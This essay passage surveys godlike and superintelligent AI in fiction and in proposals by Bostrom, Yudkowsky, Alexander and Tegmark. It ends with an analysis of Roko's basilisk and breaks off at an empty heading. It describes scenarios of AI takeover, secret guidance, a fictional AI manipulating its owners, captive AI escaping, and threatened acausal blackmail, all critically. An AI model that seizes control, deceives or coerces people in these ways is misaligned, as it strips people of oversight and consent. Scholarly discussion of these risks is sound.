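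The Eschaton has this rule because travel faster than light would also allow travel into the past, where somebody might prevent it from ever existing. A mind with almost any goal has a reason to protect its own existence, so Stross can leave everything else about the Eschaton unknown. In the plot, an old-fashioned empire tries to send a war fleet to arrive before its enemy does. An engineer who secretly works for the Eschaton introduces a small timing error that makes the fleet arrive too late to break the rule, so the Eschaton itself can stay offstage.

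It is right to deny being a god in the sense of classical theism, since it has ancestors and worries about being erased. But it moves billions of people without asking and issues a commandment backed by a threat, and no one can challenge its power. People on the resettled planets have good reason to obey it, whether or not it calls itself a god.

In Dan Simmons's *Hyperion* and *The Fall of Hyperion*, the creation of a god is the subject of a political dispute among machines. The AIs of the TechnoCore, which broke away from human control centuries earlier, belong to three factions. The Stables want to keep humanity, the Volatiles want to get rid of it, and the Ultimates care only about building an Ultimate Intelligence, even if it replaces them. An AI that supports this project is in much the same position as the human engineers in Good's argument, who build a machine that will make them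 unnecessary.

The Ultimate Intelligence hardly appears. An AI called Ummon describes it, in riddles modelled on Zen stories, to an artificial copy of the poet John Keats. Ummon says that the machine god already exists in the far future, that it is at war with another god that arose from human consciousness, and that part of this second god has fled back through time. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that the titles and structure of the two books follow Keats's poems about the younger Greek gods overthrowing the older ones. That myth parallels the machines' quarrel and helps the reader understand it.

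Ummon's riddles make him sound wise, but a reader can't check whether they contain any wisdom. The war between the two gods is easy to follow mainly because it resembles a war between countries, with fugitives and agents. According to the same encyclopedia, stories about gods generally have severe literary problems when they try to convey a transcendent experience with the stock figures of science fiction. Simmons partly avoids these problems by writing mostly about the human pilgrims.

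### Lem's Golem and Jonze's Samantha

In *Golem XIV*, the Polish writer Stanisław Lem lets a machine talk for most of the book. The Pentagon builds a series of computers to plan its wars, but the last two lose interest in war. One, Honest Annie, stops communicating with her makers. The other, Golem XIV, turns to philosophy and lectures to human audiences. According to Cannonball Read's *Golem XIV* (2021), Lem presents the book as a historical document, with a foreword dated 2027, two lectures, and an afterword that a scientist writes in 2047, after both machines have gone.

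According to Wikipedia's *Golem XIV*, Golem pauses its own development because it would otherwise become unable to talk to people. Its first lecture is about humanity. The last, "About Itself", came out in August 1981, according to the date in Telltale Books' *Lecture XLIII—About Itself*. In it, Golem explains that minds can rise through a series of levels separated by zones of silence. Minds on opposite sides of a zone cannot converse, and to cross one, a mind must rebuild itself without knowing whether it will survive. Honest Annie has already crossed, so Golem understands her about as little as people will understand Golem once it follows. Lem's zones are differences in how minds are built, unlike Vinge's, which are regions of space.

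Lem later commented that working on the lectures had led him to think a mind could exist without a personality. Golem has no character of its own. It can imitate one, but doing so restricts its thinking. The audience therefore hears a reduced version of the machine, much as a small child hears only a small part of what an adult thinks when the adult explains death.

But Lem had to write the lectures. He said in the same comment that their views were generally his own, though Golem states them more emphatically and sometimes exaggerates. One is that living things exist to pass on the genetic code, an idea Lem said he had published three years before Richard Dawkins called it the selfishness of genes. He didn't share Golem's opinion that human emotions are superfluous. The lectures are impressive because Lem was an original thinker, but their arguments are still human ones, since Lem couldn't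 have written anything truly beyond human understanding.

Lem also jokes about this idea in the mock encyclopedia that appears with *Golem XIV* in the English edition of *Imaginary Magnitude*. He explains how language might develop beyond human use. People replace a long description with one word, such as "drive-in" for a business whose customers stay in their cars. Repeating this process would compress whole theories, and then whole sciences, into single words. Golem mostly uses the third level of such a language, where one short sentence would take about 135 years to say in a human language.

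Lem's encyclopedia describes a definition so long that a person would die before reaching the end. At 150 words a minute, without a break, it comes to about 10.6 billion words, or the length of a hundred thousand novels. A short word saves time only if the listener already has the idea it stands for, so a person would have to understand the definition before shortening it.

On this account, a human with enough time and memory could understand Golem's sentence. The encyclopedia also contains a "Golem paradox" that no human language or mathematics can express, and prints it as a line of gibberish. Lem presumably typed the line at random, but a real message from a superintelligence might look exactly like it. Anything an author offers that readers can check will be human in scale, and they have to take the rest on trust.

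In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), the AIs depart more gently. A lonely man, Theodore, falls in love with Samantha, an AI who exists for him only as a voice. When he eventually asks whether she talks to anyone else, he learns that she is talking to 8,316 others at that moment and is in love with 641 of them. She also talks to other AIs without using words. Before all the AIs leave, she compares her time with him to a book she loves but now reads so slowly that the spaces between the words are almost infinite.

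The figure of 8,316 shows her difference from Theodore more plainly than a clever speech could. But it is evidence of capacity rather than depth, since a fairly simple program can also hold thousands of conversations at once. The comparison with a book better conveys how human company might feel to a much faster mind. Jonze never says where the AIs go or what they do there.

Golem, Honest Annie and Samantha all depart without harming humanity. This ending is hopeful, but also convenient for an author who has run out of plausible things for the machine to say. Beresford solved the same problem by killing his hero. A real superintelligence might have no reason to leave, particularly if it still needed the Earth's power stations and chip factories.

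### Silence and negative theology

Lem.pl's page on *Golem XIV* describes the end of the story as an "inexplicable departure from the human world". The reader knows that Golem isn't a soldier, a servant or a person, and that it doesn't have human feelings, but nobody can say what it is after it falls silent.

This resembles negative theology, also called apophatic theology, the view that people can describe God only by what God is not. Its supporters point out that people learn a word such as "wise" from human beings, who acquire their wisdom and may lose it, so the word misleads when applied to God. The Jewish philosopher Maimonides concluded in the twelfth century that "God is wise" can only mean that God is not ignorant. The Christian author known as Pseudo-Dionysius, writing around the year 500, had gone further, denying that either description applies to God and finally that even the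 denials were adequate. *Learned ignorance* (Franke, 2012) traces a long Western tradition that treats this kind of unknowing as a virtue.

Lem knew the theology he was echoing. Nautilus' *The Book No One Read* describes his *Summa Technologiae*, from the early 1960s, as a secular counterpart to Thomas Aquinas's great work. But in an interview quoted in Rothfork's *Lem*, he said he was an atheist "for moral reasons", because the world seemed too painful for anyone to have made it on purpose. He also asked readers not to take Golem's farewell entirely seriously.

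Lem most resembles the theologians in his method, since both describe something by taking human qualities away from it, but their reasons differ. For a theologian such as Maimonides, God is beyond description because God is not one more thing in the universe, so people could not describe God however intelligent they became. Golem is beyond description because it is more intelligent than people, and Honest Annie is more intelligent than Golem. A person who reached their levels of intelligence would understand both.

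Golem's silence is also poor evidence of its greatness, because a machine would stop answering questions whether it had risen beyond speech or broken down. Theologians instead argue that the world needs an uncaused source, and then that such a source would be unlike anything in the world. A critic can attack either step, whereas the people around Golem have only its silence to interpret.

### People who study what the machines leave behind

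A story about people overtaken by a superintelligence can avoid these difficulties, because the author has to imagine only human thoughts. Stross does this in *Accelerando* (2005), which follows three generations of one family through the singularity. Manfred Macx, an inventor who gives his ideas away, can just about keep up with the changes at first. By the time of his grandson Sirhan, machines have taken most of the planets apart to build computers around the Sun. The machines trade under a system called Economics 2.0, and anyone who wants to take part must give up most of what makes them human. The remaining people call the machines the Vile Offspring and look for somewhere else to live.

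Readers learn about Economics 2.0 from its effects, without learning how it works. Stross also suggests why such minds might not spread through the Galaxy. Most of their thinking depends on enormous flows of data between neighbouring computers, and a traveller to another star would lose nearly all of this. His machine civilisations therefore tend to stay in their home systems, unlike the expanding bubble that Moravec predicted. The idea is speculative, but it follows from the real difficulty of sending data over long distances, and readers can examine it without knowing what the machines think about.

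The family's robot cat, Aineko, shows how a superior mind could live among people unnoticed. It begins as a toy, becomes far more intelligent than its owners, and manipulates them for decades. It keeps the shape of a cat, which encourages them to underestimate it.

Ted Chiang's "Catching Crumbs from the Table", a story of about a thousand words published in *Nature* in 2000, shows what superior minds mean for human scientists. It takes the form of an editorial in a future scientific journal, which has received no original research for 25 years. The superior minds belong to "metahumans" rather than machines. Metahumans are people whose brains were altered by gene therapy before birth, and they exchange their findings directly from brain to brain. Human journals receive only simplified versions, and human scientists have become interpreters. Some try to make sense of metahuman writings, while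 others take metahuman inventions apart or study metahuman laboratories from a distance.

Some people in the story think this interpretive work is a waste of time, like Native Americans doing research on bronze when they could buy European steel. The editorial argues that the comparison would work better if humans were competing with metahumans. It notes that interpreters sometimes find uses for metahuman inventions that the inventors overlooked, and that ordinary humans developed the therapy that produced the metahumans. Chiang doesn't have to invent a metahuman idea to write this, only imitate how scientists talk when they are trying to keep up their spirits.

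Go provides a small real test of his idea. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, partly with moves that experts at first took for mistakes. Professionals then began to study the moves of such programs. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021, and reported in 2023 that human play improved markedly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before. They had evidently learned from the programs, even though the programs could not explain their moves.

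Go is a favourable case because its rules are simple and a player can test a strange move by playing the game out. Chiang's scientists have to interpret results from a science whose questions they may not understand. Even in Go, a player who copies a program's move without understanding the reason for it is in trouble as soon as his opponent replies unexpectedly.

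## Serious proposals about a godlike AI

People who expect somebody to build a godlike machine have to decide whether anyone should build it and what it should do with its power, whereas a novelist can write it out of the story by making it leave, crash or fall silent.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and controls the main features of its territory, such as taxes and the division of land. A superintelligent machine could be a singleton if nothing else could thwart its plans. So could a worldwide dictatorship or democratic republic. Even a moral code might qualify if it told its followers to favour each other and nearly everyone therefore found it worthwhile to join.

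A singleton need not be intelligent or intrusive. Bostrom imagines a machine that enforces only a few background rules, so people hardly notice it. It would still be a god in that nobody could refuse its power.

All singletons can solve problems of global coordination, such as arms races, which are expensive even when they don't end in war. The danger is that "all the eggs are in one basket". If a country adopts a ruinous economic system today, its neighbours may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and reformers can point to better-run places. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures because it would have no neighbours.

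Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because bands of hunters had merged into chiefdoms, then into states and international organisations. The recent record is more mixed, since the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now, largely because empires broke up.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

In chapter ten of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom also sorted superintelligent machines by what their owners would let them do. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own under an open-ended mandate, such as protecting humanity. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* summarises this division. Quillette's *Superintelligence 10 Years On* (2024) matched oracles with ChatGPT, genies with customised versions of it that can take actions,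 and sovereigns with digital government. None of these is superintelligent, but the comparison shows how easily one type becomes another, since a chatbot that only answers questions becomes a genie when somebody gives it access to an email account.

An oracle looks safest because people could keep it in a sealed room, but they would build it in order to act on its answers. If it designed a cancer drug that no chemist fully understood, the chemists would have to trust the oracle or do without the drug. Bostrom suggested putting the same question to several oracles and comparing their answers, which helps only if the oracles don't share faults or collude. An oracle would also answer a bad owner's questions as readily as a good one's, so a general could ask it how to win a war of conquest.

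Like the genies in stories, a genie AI might grant a careless wish too literally. It might end an epidemic by killing the patients, for example. To avoid such mistakes, it would have to work out what people mean and care about, and a genie that could do this reliably would be almost as hard to build as a safe sovereign. Bostrom therefore thought the difference between the two was smaller than it seems.

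### From the Sysop to extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky at first wanted an AI to act as sovereign. His early programme, *The Plan to Singularity*, aimed to create at least one superhuman mind powerful enough to prevent catastrophe. He most feared the misuse of nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) then described a "Sysop" (system operator) that would run all the matter in the Solar System much as an operating system runs a computer.

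The Sysop would give each of the six billion people then alive an equal share of the Solar System and a choice between staying on Earth and moving into a computer. Each share would have about a third of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid, though nearly all of it would be part of the Sun. People could do what they liked with their own matter as long as they didn't try to harm anybody. For example, someone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get an "illegal operation" error.

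Yudkowsky's argument for a single Sysop starts from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997), in which minds live in many independent computer communities. If attack is easier than defence, one aggressive community could destroy all the others. Yudkowsky compared waiting for an aggressor to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each new community has a 1 in 52 chance of being an aggressor, the chance that 200 of them are all peaceful is about 2 per cent. If defence is easier, a cruel ruler could create and torture trillions of minds, and nobody could break in to stop it.

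He dismissed the worry that power would corrupt the Sysop, arguing that evolution gave people a tendency to abuse power and that a machine need not have it. That may be true, but a machine with the wrong goal could do as much harm without that tendency. He accepted that the case for a Sysop depended on facts, and that it would fail if, for example, no single entity could be trusted with so much power.

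*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a goal for the machine. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A follows his decision but not his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky's machine would do the same for humanity, predicting what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", had become more like the people they wish to be, and had developed together. It would then act where those wishes agree.

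He described several ways the prediction could go wrong. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's future wishes are, and "muddle" is how far they contradict one another. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as he is now. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might count for more than a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. The machine would also need much less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. If human wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would shut itself down.

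Yudkowsky preferred this to a list of commandments because any list would leave something out. He cited the world of Prime Intellect as one possible result, though he thought careless programmers would more likely kill everyone. He also liked that "at no point does humanity turn its destiny over to an external god". If the plan failed, he wrote, "Applied Theology" remained an option, a name he borrowed from the discipline in Vinge's novel.

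A machine that extrapolates people's wishes may still be a god, though. If it overrides what people say they want because it has calculated what they would want later, it has the same power over them as any other ruler, and they could not check the calculation. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted future and answer only yes or no, but he recognized that the judge could choose wrongly. Someone from the America of 1800 would have found much of the year 2000 horrifying, including changes that most people now regard as moral progress. A judge who rejected everything shocking would block such progress, while a more tolerant judge might approve a disaster.

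Human wishes also might not converge, in which case the result would depend on how the programmers chose to combine them. Yudkowsky hoped that the machine would replace the programmers' method with a better one, but he admitted that different starting methods might lead to different final ones.

### Alexander's case for a gardener

Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, gave the best-known argument for wanting a godlike AI in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). He took the name Moloch from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", in which Moloch, a god associated with child sacrifice, stands for much that is inhuman in modern civilisation. Alexander uses it to mean competition that nobody controls and that leaves everybody worse off.

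One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month. Without filters, they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm uses one, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches off his filter earns $999, while the others earn $699. Every farmer has the same reason to switch off his filter, and if they all do, their income falls back to zero.

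Alexander finds the same pattern in arms races, political campaigns and science. People who sacrifice something valuable gain an advantage, their rivals copy them to keep up, and in the end nobody has an advantage but the valuable thing is gone. He lists four restraints that have kept this from destroying everything people care about:

1. Resources are sometimes plentiful enough for people to survive without competing as hard as they can.
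2. Physical limits make some sacrifices useless. An employer gains nothing by denying workers all sleep.
3. Companies and politicians often have to please customers and voters in order to win.
4. People coordinate through laws, customs and governments.

In "Meditations on Moloch," Scott Alexander argues that technology could weaken all four limits on destructive competition, which he personifies as the god Moloch. Minds that can copy themselves could use up any surplus, machines don't need sleep, and companies that employ and sell to machines would have little reason to please people. Governments compete too, so they can fall into the same traps. Alexander concludes that only "another god" can kill Moloch. He wants a superintelligence that shares human values to tend the universe like a gardener, with enough power to stop any competition that would destroy those values.

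*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander assumes people are completely selfish, and that his conclusions change if they are only 95 per cent selfish. Real communities also do better than his fish farmers. The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully for generations, sometimes centuries, by watching one another and punishing cheats. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and largely did so without a world ruler. Alexander can answer that future technology will make cooperation much harder, but that is a forecast, and better monitoring could make it easier.

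If several companies race to build the gardener, the race is itself one of Alexander's traps. Each company has a reason to cut back on safety testing, because the least careful one may win. Alexander knew that the first superintelligence might serve Moloch, but he thought there was a chance to build a better one.

### One ruler or many

A superintelligent ruler could end the fish farmers' problem by making everyone use a filter, but it could just as easily make everyone switch theirs off. Concentrated power solves coordination problems in people's favour only if the ruler has the right goals, and the orthogonality thesis implies that a ruler wouldn't have them just because it was intelligent.

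Suppose that each superintelligence independently has a 10 per cent chance of having disastrous goals. With a single ruler, the risk of disaster is 10 per cent. With five machines, any one of which could destroy the rest, as in Yudkowsky's card game, the risk is the chance that at least one is bad, which is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 per cent. But if any three could restrain the other two, a disaster would require at least three bad machines, and the risk would fall to about 0.9 per cent.

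The choice therefore depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether the machines' faults are independent. If five companies trained their machines on the same text by the same methods, all five might share a fault, and the risk would go back up to about 10 per cent. Five machines with good but different goals might also fight one another.

A ruler's goals also have to stay right. If they had a 0.1 per cent chance of going wrong each year, they would have only a 37 per cent chance of still being right after a thousand years. A machine could protect its goals against change, but this would preserve bad goals as well as good ones. Human tyrannies often soften when the tyrant dies, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin, but a machine need not die. It also might not depend on helpers, whereas kings have always needed generals and officials. Ruling without helpers would free it from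 their selfish demands, but would also remove the people best placed to stop it.

A single AI ruler may never emerge. Robin Hanson, an American economist, debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008, in posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought that one self-improving system could leave the rest of the world far behind. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations, which rivals would buy or copy. AI has so far developed more as Hanson expected, with several companies close behind one another. That could change if AI takes over AI research completely, since a lead of a few months would then matter much more.

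The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 2019 that superintelligence could consist of many services, each with a limited task, budget and running time. One might design proteins and another check the designs, but none would have a plan for the world. This would avoid much of the danger of a sovereign. It would be harder to sell, though, because many customers would rather pay for one agent that handles a whole project than coordinate fifty services themselves.

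### Tegmark's gods

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared twelve possible futures in *Life 3.0* (2017). *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) briefly describes each one. Five of the futures differ mainly in who controls whom.

| Scenario | Who is in control | What people lose |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent dictator | An AI openly rules people | The power to choose or change the rules |
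| Protector god | An AI secretly guides people | The truth about who is in charge, and any help that would reveal it |
| Enslaved god | Some people control an AI, and through it everyone else | For those outside the group, any means of resisting |
| Gatekeeper | An AI blocks rival superintelligences and otherwise interferes as little as possible | Further technological progress |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state bans some AI research | Privacy and free inquiry |

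Most people under the benevolent dictator approve of its strict rules. Their approval is some evidence that they live well, but it isn't consent if they can't withdraw it.

Tegmark's protector god maximises happiness while preserving people's feeling that they control their own lives, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. It has to let some preventable suffering happen, because people would soon guess it existed if every sick child recovered. Religious thinkers face a similar question about why a good God permits suffering, and some reply that constant miracles would leave no room for human freedom. That reply is weaker for Tegmark's machine, which protects only the feeling of control.

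People keep control of the enslaved god, so the outcome depends on who those people are. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argue that everyone exposed to the risk of creating a superintelligence should share in the benefits. Sharing might cost the owners very little, because if the machine made the world economy a thousand times larger, 1 per cent of the new output would be about ten times everything the world produces today. But no one could force the owners to hand it over. Keeping the machine captive might also be a serious wrong if it were conscious. If it wanted to escape, its captors would have to outwit it indefinitely.

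### The cosmic host

These proposals assume that the new machine would be the greatest mind in existence. In a draft paper, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) asks how the machine should behave if greater minds exist. He uses "cosmic host" for whatever beings have the most influence over everything that exists. They might be advanced alien civilisations, other superintelligences, the builders of a simulation we live in, or a god.

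He thinks a host probably exists, because there are several independent ways for one to exist. An infinite universe would contain infinitely many civilisations, for example. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Members of the host may have norms, as countries and clubs do, either because advanced minds come to want similar things or because they find it useful to cooperate.
2. People would have reasons to respect these norms. Some are prudential, since the host might affect their future. Others are moral, much as a guest should follow the rules of the house even if they seem odd.
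3. A superintelligence would understand the norms better than people do and would have more power to act on them.
4. People should therefore try to build a superintelligence that is a "good cosmic citizen", which cooperates and doesn't insist on its own way.

Such a machine would be easier to live with if limited resources could satisfy its goals than if it always wanted more. Bostrom points out that people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. The expected number of galaxies is the same, but one galaxy would already give people nearly everything they want.

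Bostrom also suggests that the host may want humanity to build superintelligence, and may dislike delays that could become permanent. He compares two six-month pauses. In one, a company with a year's lead stops to check its safety measures. In the other, governments impose a worldwide ban. He thinks the ban is more likely to prevent superintelligence permanently, because public hostility and the agencies enforcing it might grow during the pause.

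*What can we say about the cosmic host?* asks whether the idea is mostly unfalsifiable, and objects that it relies on poorly supported assumptions about what aliens and superintelligences would want. This is a serious problem for practical advice. Even if a host exists, it might prefer that young civilisations never build such machines, and nobody has any evidence either way. The case for a modest and cooperative machine is stronger if it doesn't rely on the host, since those qualities would also benefit people on Earth.

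The Mormon transhumanist Lincoln Cannon welcomed Bostrom's paper. In *God, the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (2024), he argues that one cannot coherently trust in a superhuman future for humanity while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. His argument works best for gods who were once something like people. The God of classical theism would not belong to a host, because the other members and their universes would depend on God to exist.

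### Calls to slow down or stop

Some people want nobody to build a machine god of any kind, at least for now. The historian Michael Bess imagined an AI called Tóngzhì that spreads into the material world as a fairly harmless demigod. But in *Plan B for Strong AI*, Bess (2020) notes that it could equally turn out malicious, or ignore people as people ignore their gut bacteria, and concludes that humanity should not build such machines.

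Ian Hogarth, a British investor in AI companies, made the phrase "God-like AI" widely known in a *Financial Times* essay in April 2023. He used it to mean a superintelligent computer that learns by itself and can transform the world. According to Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), he warned that such a system could make humanity obsolete or destroy it, and urged companies to cooperate, spend more on safety research and accept government oversight. Hogarth knew the industry as an investor and was arguing against his own short-term financial interest, which makes his warning more credible but doesn't make his prediction any more so. Two months after the essay, the British government chose him to lead its new AI safety taskforce.

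In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Yudkowsky had by then given up hope of building a safe sovereign soon. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares called for an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence.

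AI companies, by contrast, were announcing plans to build superintelligence. Sam Altman wrote in June 2025 that OpenAI was, before anything else, "a superintelligence research company". In July Mark Zuckerberg promised that Meta would bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone, which he contrasted with plans to direct superintelligence centrally. In November Mustafa Suleyman said that Microsoft would build a "humanist superintelligence" that stays within limits and serves people.

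In Bostrom's terms, Zuckerberg was offering everybody a genie. That would spread power more widely than one sovereign would, as long as Meta couldn't control all the genies. Suleyman's examples included systems for particular fields such as medicine. A system that outperformed every doctor but could do little else would not be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. A ban on superintelligence might therefore permit some of what Microsoft described but rule out what OpenAI said it existed to build.

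Critics of a ban say it would need a world authority with powers close to those of a singleton, as in Tegmark's "1984". For now, it would probably need less. Training a leading model takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could monitor the data centres and chip makers without monitoring private communications. But as researchers find ways to train equally capable models on fewer chips, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller computers.

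## Threats and bargains from a god that does not yet exist

In 2010 a member of an internet forum suggested that a superintelligence might influence people before anyone builds it, because they can predict how it would treat them later. His argument resembles a much older one about belief in God.

### Pascal's wager

The French mathematician Blaise Pascal (1623–1662) thought that reason could not settle whether God exists, but that everyone has to live as if the answer were yes or no. In the notes that became his *Pensées*, he treated this choice as a bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives the payoffs in a table, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ can be any finite numbers:

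| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

To find the expected value of a choice, a gambler multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds the results. If the probability that God exists is p, wagering for God has an expected value of

∞ × p + f₁ × (1 − p) = ∞

Pascal argued that wagering for God has an infinite expected value if there is any chance, however small, that God exists, while wagering against God has only a finite one. He concluded that everyone should wager for God. He knew that people can't believe something just by deciding to, so he advised unbelievers to take holy water and have masses said until belief followed.

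Because the reward is infinite, Pascal's calculation gives a possible wager for God the same value as a certain one. Tossing a coin and wagering for God only if it lands heads has an expected value of half of infinity, which is still infinity. Going out for a hamburger instead also has infinite expected value, if there is any chance of converting later.

Pascal's table also includes only one god. The French philosopher Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could reason the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mentions a harder case, Michael Martin's "perverse master", who punishes people who wager for him and rewards those who don't. Defenders of Pascal reply that some gods are more probable than others, perhaps because a long tradition supports them or because a perfect God is a simpler hypothesis.

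### Roko's basilisk

On 23 July 2010 a user called Roko published a post on Less Wrong, a forum about rationality that Yudkowsky had founded. The humanist chaplain Greg Epstein dates the post to 2011 in *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, but the anthropologist Beth Singler gives the correct year in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*. The mistake may come from the name "Roko's basilisk", which another user coined in early 2011. A basilisk is a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. In David Langford's story "BLIT" (1988), the word means an image that harms anyone who sees it.

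Yudkowsky deleted the post, but RationalWiki's hostile page *Roko's basilisk* quotes its main passage. Roko was writing about a well-meaning machine that carried out Yudkowsky's plan of acting on humanity's extrapolated wishes. He suggested it might have committed itself to punishing people who knew about dangers to human survival but gave less than 100 per cent of their disposable income to reducing them. People who ignored the problem would live in "fun and plenty", while perhaps half of the donors would live in hell. In the version that became famous, the machine punishes anyone who knew it could exist and didn't help to build it.

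The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence with good aims will probably exist one day.
2. About 150,000 people die every day, and it could have saved many of them, so it would want people to have built it sooner.
3. It can't act on the past, but people in the past can predict what it will do. If they expect punishment for not helping, more of them will help.
4. It therefore has a reason to be a machine that really does punish them.
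5. If they have died, it can punish exact simulations of them.
6. A threat works only on people who know about it, so anyone who reads the argument is now in danger.

Roko was arguing against building such a machine, although later accounts often present him as recruiting people to build it. He wanted its designers to choose a goal that could not involve threats against the people trying to help. He called the punishment "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

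He also proposed a cheap escape. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a person who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch of reality, so he could buy one and promise to donate the winnings. But lotteries pay out less than they take in, so his average gift across all the branches would be smaller than the price of the ticket.

### How a prediction could affect a choice

Steps 3 and 4 depend on an unusual view of rational choice, which is easiest to see in Newcomb's problem. A predictor that is nearly always right sets out a clear box containing $1,000 and a closed box. The player may take both boxes or only the closed one. The predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

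According to causal decision theory, the standard view among philosophers, the player should take both boxes. The closed box already contains the money or it doesn't, so taking both brings $1,000 more in either case. But if the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, players who take only the closed box receive an average of $990,000 (0.99 × $1,000,000), while players who take both average $11,000 (0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000).

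Yudkowsky developed an alternative, timeless decision theory, which recommends taking only the closed box. The predictor works by modelling how the player thinks, so the prediction and the choice come from the same reasoning. The player should therefore choose as if he were settling both, though nothing travels back in time. In *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes this less mysterious by supposing that the predictor runs an exact simulation of the player. The player can't tell whether he is the original or the simulation, so his choice may be causing the prediction.

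In Roko's scenario, the human predicts what the machine will do. The Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* explains this with a person, Alice, and a later machine, Bob. Alice knows Bob's program exactly and can see that he will treat her badly unless she leaves him a large sum of money. If Bob followed causal decision theory, he would not punish her, because doing so could not change whether she had paid, and Alice could see this in his program. If he followed Yudkowsky's theory, he might treat his decision to punish her as linked to her prediction of it, which would give him a reason to carry out the threat.

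### Why the threat fails

Once the machine exists, it can't gain anything by punishing people, because torturing them wouldn't change what they donated and would only use up resources. Anyone who accepts causal decision theory can reject the argument for this reason alone.

The argument also fails under Yudkowsky's theory, because real people are not in Alice's position. Alice has read Bob's program, so her fear depends on what he will actually do. Someone who has only read a forum post would be just as frightened whether or not the machine later punished anyone, so the machine could get all the benefits of the fear without carrying out the punishment. Yudkowsky made this point in 2014, and added that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to set themselves up for such blackmail even if they tried.

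A person can also remove the motive for a threat by being known to ignore threats. Suppose a machine loses 1 unit when it carries out a threat and gains 10 when someone gives in. If a fraction q of people give in, the machine gains an average of 10q − (1 − q) per person threatened, which is positive only if q is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If nobody gives in, the machine loses 1 unit on each threat it carries out.

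Yudkowsky gives a similar rule for a game in which two players must agree on how to split $10 or get nothing. If the other player demands $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns slightly less than $5 on average, so the other player would do better to ask for the fair share of $5. But according to the Alignment Forum, nobody has yet worked out a complete decision theory that accepts every good bargain and is provably safe from blackmail.

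Martin's perverse master also has a machine counterpart. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a machine that tortures everyone who didn't help build it, and the same chance of one that tortures everyone who did. He assigns a value of −1,000,000 to being tortured and −10 to the effort of helping.

| Choice | Expected loss from the first machine | Expected loss from the second machine | Cost of helping | Total |
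|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 0 | −1,000 | −10 | −1,010 |
| Don't help | −1,000 | 0 | 0 | −1,000 |

The two threats cancel, leaving only the loss from helping. If he had considered only the first machine, helping would have looked far better, at −10 against −1,000 for not helping.

However, this cancellation works only if the two machines are almost equally likely. Helping becomes the better choice again if the first is more likely by just over 1 in 100,000, and nobody can estimate such probabilities that precisely. It is easy to invent reasons on either side. Ellison's AM tortures people because of what its builders did, and a machine might also punish people for giving in to threats. Pascal's defenders can appeal to centuries of tradition to favour one god over another, but no evidence favours either of these machines.

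Pascal's table also assumes that people's bets don't affect whether God exists. The basilisk will exist only if people build it, so those who help out of fear make the punishment more likely. If everyone ignored the threat, there would be no machine to carry it out.

Step 5 is open to the objection Flew made to Tipler's resurrection, that a simulation of a dead person may not be that person. The machine would also need an enormous amount of information about the person, most of which would no longer exist. A machine that torments people for giving too little to charity is also hardly acting on humanity's considered wishes. Yudkowsky said that if he ever expected a design to behave like that, he would build a different one.

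### The ban and its effects

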